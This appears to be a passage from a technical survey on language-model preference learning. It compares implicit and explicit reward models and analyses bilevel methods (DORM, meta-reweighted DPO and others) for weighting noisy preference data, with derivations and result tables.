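Even where the substitution is exact, a reward computed from a policy may generalise differently from a separate reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting models, with the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* The explicit model computes the reward as a linear function of the network's internal representation of the whole answer. The implicit model uses β log(π_θ/π_ref), as DPO does.

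They trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. The table gives the share of unseen pairs that each kind ranked correctly. "Reworded" means paraphrased or translated answers for the chat data, and a different set of problems for the mathematics data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
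| UltraFeedback (chat) | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit model does worse when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same, and better when it is trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the second result.

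An implicit reward model can raise an answer's reward only by making its particular tokens more likely. If training makes "Yes" more likely, other tokens must become less likely, possibly including "Sure", whose reward then falls. An explicit reward model instead raises the reward of any answer with a similar internal representation. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit model provably stays at 50% accuracy on tokens missing from the training data, while an explicit model can rank them correctly.

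In a controlled test, researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

Another possible explanation is that an implicit model can recognise good answers only if it learns to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, although it never produced a valid cycle.

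These results apply most directly to SAIL's self-labelling variants, which use the implicit reward to judge newly worded answers. Even so, DPP had a higher win rate on both larger models than DPR, which had a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues measured only ranking accuracy, which is not the same as the quality of the trained policy.

The largest language models in the SAIL, listwise and implicit-reward experiments had 8 billion parameters, far more than the four-layer transformers on which Zeng and colleagues tested their penalty method. These experiments do not show how the gains or the generalisation gap would change in larger models.

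## Learning weights for preference data

The robust losses for flawed labels allow for the same amount of error in every comparison, although some comparisons are more reliable than others. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that put the share of noisy preference labels at between 19% and 40%. A designer could give each comparison its own weight in training, but thousands of weights are too many to tune by hand.

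Bilevel optimisation can set them automatically. The lower level trains a model on the weighted comparisons, and the upper level looks for the weights whose trained model does best on a separate, trusted validation set:

minimise L_val(θ*(w)) over w, where θ*(w) minimises Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) over θ.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, and θ is the parameters of the lower-level model, which can be a reward model or, with the DPO loss, a policy. The training and validation datasets are fixed, so the comparisons stay the same as the model changes. But the weights affect the validation loss only through the trained model, so the whole hypergradient is indirect, as in reward shaping.

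### The hypergradient for one weight

The implicit formula for the hypergradient applies here too. The gradient of the weighted training loss is Σⱼ wⱼ∇ℓⱼ, so the mixed derivative for wᵢ is simply ∇ℓᵢ. With H = Σⱼ wⱼ∇²ℓⱼ as the Hessian of the weighted training loss, the formula gives

dL_val/dwᵢ = −(∇L_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

If the product after the minus sign is positive, extra weight on example i lowers the validation loss, so a descent step raises wᵢ. As before, solving one linear system, Hv = ∇L_val, is enough for all the weights. Only relative weights matter, because doubling all of them does not change θ*.

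A cheaper version unrolls a single training step, θ′ = θ − ηΣⱼ wⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ). The step moves by −η∇ℓᵢ for each unit of wᵢ, so

dL_val(θ′)/dwᵢ = −η (∇L_val)ᵀ ∇ℓᵢ.

The Hessian has gone. An example now gains weight whenever a small step that reduces its loss would also reduce the validation loss.

Dropping the Hessian can change whether an example's weight goes up or down. Suppose the model has two parameters, with curvature 10 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

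| | First parameter | Second parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation gradient | 1 | 1 | |
| Example gradient | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Plain product | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Product divided by curvature | 0.1 | −1 | −0.9 |

The one-step rule raises the example's weight, while the full hypergradient lowers it. In the first step, the example pushes the first parameter in a helpful direction twice as strongly as it pushes the second in a harmful one. But the rest of the training data soon limits how far the first parameter moves, while the second keeps moving in the harmful direction. With a step size of 0.1, the example's net effect on the validation loss becomes harmful on the third step.

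The two rules always give the same sign if the curvature is the same in every direction, or if the example's gradient is parallel to the validation gradient. They also stop at the same place if the weights are flexible enough to bring the validation gradient to zero. Otherwise they can converge to different weights.

### Overfitting the validation set

Flexible weights can overfit a small validation set. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and the designer has 1,000 training comparisons and ten validation comparisons of this pair. With a separate weight for each training comparison, the upper level can make A's weighted share of training wins match its share of validation wins. If A wins eight of the ten validation comparisons, the learned reward gap is log 4, about 1.4, instead of the correct 2.2. About a third of the time, A wins all ten. The upper level then drives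 the weight of every training comparison that B won towards zero, and the reward gap grows without limit.

Unweighted training would have estimated A's share to within about one percentage point. Learning the weights freely loses that information and makes the estimate as noisy as training on the ten validation comparisons alone. In a real model, comparisons share parameters, which limits how closely the weights can fit the validation set, but thousands of weights can still overfit a small one substantially.

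A designer can reduce the risk by using fewer weights, computing them with a small network, or penalising weights that move far from an initial guess. None of these methods corrects a biased validation set. If the people who labelled it favoured long answers, the upper level will give more weight to training comparisons with the same bias.

### DORM

Zhang and colleagues apply the formulation to a reward model with 12 billion parameters. The model is trained with squared error loss to predict ratings on 12 attributes, and the reward is a weighted sum of these predictions.

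Before any bilevel training, each example gets a prior weight exp(U − cD). U is the variance of the model's predictions when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and D measures how far the average prediction is from the label. The weighting assumes that examples with varied predictions can be useful for training, whereas consistent predictions far from the label suggest that the label is wrong. In a check on one dataset, examples that people had found hard to separate averaged U = 0.23 and D = 0.34, and artificially corrupted ones averaged 0.14 and 0.62. With c = 1, these averages give weights of 0.90 and 0.62.

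The upper objective is the validation loss plus a quadratic penalty for moving away from the prior weights. DORM minimises it with a first-order penalty method that keeps two copies of the model. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The first copy takes a gradient step on the weighted training loss. It stands in for θ*.
2. The second copy takes a step on the validation loss plus λ times the weighted training loss, with λ = 10.
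3. Each weight moves against λ times the difference between the example's loss under the second copy and under the first. The penalty also pulls it towards its prior value.

An example therefore loses weight if fitting the validation data makes the model fit that example worse. In the two-parameter case above, fully trained copies would differ by −0.01 in the first parameter and −0.2 in the second. This difference raises the example's loss by 0.09, and multiplying by 10 gives 0.9, the exact hypergradient. DORM approximates this full hypergradient, not just the one-step version, as long as both copies stay close to fully trained while the weights change.

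To save computation, however, the implementation uses one weight per dataset. The 50,000 training examples come from five datasets, so the upper-level problem has five variables. That makes overfitting much less likely, but the weights can't separate good labels from bad ones within a dataset. Having only five weights also makes little use of the hypergradient's main advantage, because a designer could vary them one at a time.

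During training, the weight of HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, rose from 0.26 to 0.32. The weight of OpenAssistant2 fell from 0.13 to 0.07 and that of OffsetBias from 0.16 to 0.06, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these two datasets are noisy or less reliable. But they set the weights using a validation set with equal numbers of examples from all five datasets. If they are right, two fifths of that validation set came from noisy or less reliable sources.

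The table gives accuracy on RewardBench with 3,500 validation examples. The first two methods also trained on these examples, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 85.3% |
| Prior weights only | 86.4% |
| Bilevel, without the prior | 89.1% |
| Full DORM | 90.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the bilevel stage, though not necessarily from the five weights. The second copy, which the paper treats as the main model, trains directly on the validation loss. The rule for combining the 12 attributes into one reward also comes from a search on the validation data. An ordinary training run with the five final weights would have shown how much the weights alone contribute.

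Accuracy rose to 91.5% with 10,000 validation examples, and to 92.1% when the training set was also doubled. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 585,000 examples, scored 90.4%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two newer models trained on a carefully filtered dataset reached 93.1%. The bilevel method lengthened each pass through the data from 2.4 to 3.5 hours, a modest increase in exchange for avoiding the Hessian.

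They also used the reward models to label data for training 7-billion-parameter policies with DPO. The policy trained on DORM's labels beat the one trained on the unweighted model's labels in 61.2% of comparisons. The judge was another reward model, which scores 87.1% on RewardBench, lower than DORM.

Another test randomly flipped some of the 50,000 training labels for a 3-billion-parameter reward model but kept 10,000 validation examples clean. With no flips, DORM scored 69.5% and unweighted training 66.8%. With 10,000 labels flipped, the scores were 65.6% and 62.0%. DORM's lead grew by less than a percentage point. This is unsurprising if its weights applied to whole datasets, because random flips affect every dataset alike.

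### Reweighting DPO without trusted labels

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) weights individual comparisons without a trusted validation set.

They first work out what ideal weights would do. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, but 20% of the recorded labels are wrong. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and DPO learns an implicit reward gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Giving labels for A 3.16 times the weight of labels for B restores the correct gap, but doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong.

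Qu and colleagues prove that the upper level finds the right ratio if it can set the weights freely and has the true split for every pair. A designer who had those splits could train on them directly, so the method's practical value depends on whether a weighting rule learned from limited information works on other pairs. Their rule is a small network that takes the sum and the difference of the two answers' implicit rewards and returns a weight between 0 and 1.

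Each round of training has four steps:

1. Weight a batch of comparisons with the current network, and take a trial DPO step from θ.
2. At the trial parameters, compute the gradient d of the upper objective on a second batch.
3. Evaluate each training example's loss at θ + εd and θ − εd, and divide the difference by 2ε.
4. Use the results to update the weighting network, then take the real DPO step from θ with the new weights.

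Step 3 computes d · ∇ℓᵢ for every example in the batch with two forward passes, without computing a separate gradient for each. The method therefore computes only the one-step hypergradient, whose sign can be reversed as in the earlier example. Memory use stays low because training updates only the LoRA parameters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model.

The upper objective measures whether the model's preferences stay consistent when a prompt is reworded. Software rewords the prompt by translating it into Chinese and back into English, and leaves the two answers unchanged. If the model gives one answer at least a 60% chance of being preferred under the original prompt, that answer becomes the label for the reworded prompt. The loss is low if the model then confidently prefers the same answer.

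A model that always preferred the longer answer would pass this test perfectly. Like SAIL's self-labelling, the objective adds no information about what people want. It may still help with random errors, because contradictory labels make a model less certain, and weights that restore its certainty will tend to favour labels that agree with the majority. That reasoning does not apply to systematic bias, which can make a model consistent but wrong.

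Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, after randomly flipping a share of the labels. They used GPT-5.1 to compare the outputs with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. In the table, "fixed rule" weights each example by the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference, and Dr.DPO is a distributionally robust form of DPO. The last column shows the results when the DPO loss on trusted labels replaces the consistency objective.

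| Task and share flipped | Fixed rule | Dr.DPO | Learned, consistency | Learned, trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 61.6% | 52.8% |
| Summaries, 30% | 61.5% | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Summaries, 40% | 49.4% | 49.6% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Dialogue, 20% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Dialogue, 30% | 63.9% | 60.6% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% | 37.5% | 39.9% | 40.6% | 39.0% |

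Ties do not count as wins, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. In the last row, the consistency method won 40.6% of comparisons and lost 16.6%.

With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of almost two points, so small differences could be due to chance. The learned rule clearly beat the fixed one in three of the six settings. However, the result for summaries at 20% depends on the confidence threshold. Changing it from 60% to 55% or 70% lowers the win rate to 54.6% or 50.9%, no better than Dr.DPO. Qu and colleagues chose 60% after comparing these same win rates.

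Trusted labels gave no clear advantage over consistency in any row. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small trusted set may not represent the full range of preferences even if every label in it is correct.

The learned weights separate correct labels from incorrect ones when errors are less common. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. For dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

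### Other choices at the upper level

*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* trains a reward model and uses it to weight the data in the lower level, where the policy learns by supervised fine-tuning with weight exp(r_φ/β) on each recorded answer. The upper-level objective measures whether the policy gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. The paper unrolls all the fine-tuning steps (50 to 200 in the experiments) to derive a hypergradient that includes second derivatives. The convergence proof assumes that −log π_θ is strongly convex, an assumption that again fails even for two actions.

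The experiments used Flan-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. Each of 18 Reddit topics was held out of reward training in turn. On average across these topics, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the human-preferred answer 66.9% of the time. The best baseline, PPO with a reward model trained on the other topics, reached 60.3%.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, put the DPO loss at the upper level and supervised fine-tuning at the lower level, and learn no data weights. They add the fine-tuning because DPO can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. They state that a small DPO step never narrows the difference between the two probabilities, but the guarantee covers their ratio instead. Suppose the preferred answer has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.1, and their log-probabilities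 rise with some parameter at rates 1 and 2. A small DPO step lowers that parameter, and the preferred answer loses 2.5 times as much probability as the rejected one, so the difference narrows.

Their method trains LoRA parameters at the upper level and the underlying model at the lower level. It uses a value penalty, which requires estimating the lowest achievable fine-tuning loss by fine-tuning a copy of the underlying model for several steps. The method therefore computes a first-order approximation to the hypergradient.

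On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 44.3% after fine-tuning, 35.4% after further training with DPO and 49.3% with the new method. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. Jian and colleagues compared their method with plain DPO, but without the estimate of the lowest loss, the penalised objective is essentially DPO plus an ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the comparison does not show what the second level adds.

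*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) learns weights for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A small network reads the prompt and chooses the weights, which the policy receives as an extra input. The method only alternates between two updates. It first freezes the weighting network and trains the policy on the policy's own highest-scoring answers. It then freezes the policy and trains the network on the same loss, plus a penalty for departing from reference weights that reward models supply.

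If the set of answers were fixed, alternating would introduce no error once the policy was fully trained. Both levels minimise the same loss, and the penalty does not involve the policy's parameters, so the indirect term vanishes by the envelope theorem. But the policy generates new answers in every round, and the weights influence those answers. As in alternating RLHF, the update ignores this dependence.

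Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier multi-objective methods, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters for summaries and 4 billion for dialogue. The reference weights are a softmax of the reward models' scores, so the objective on which an answer already scores highest gets the largest weight. The weights therefore reflect the policy's current balance between objectives, which may differ from the balance a user wants.
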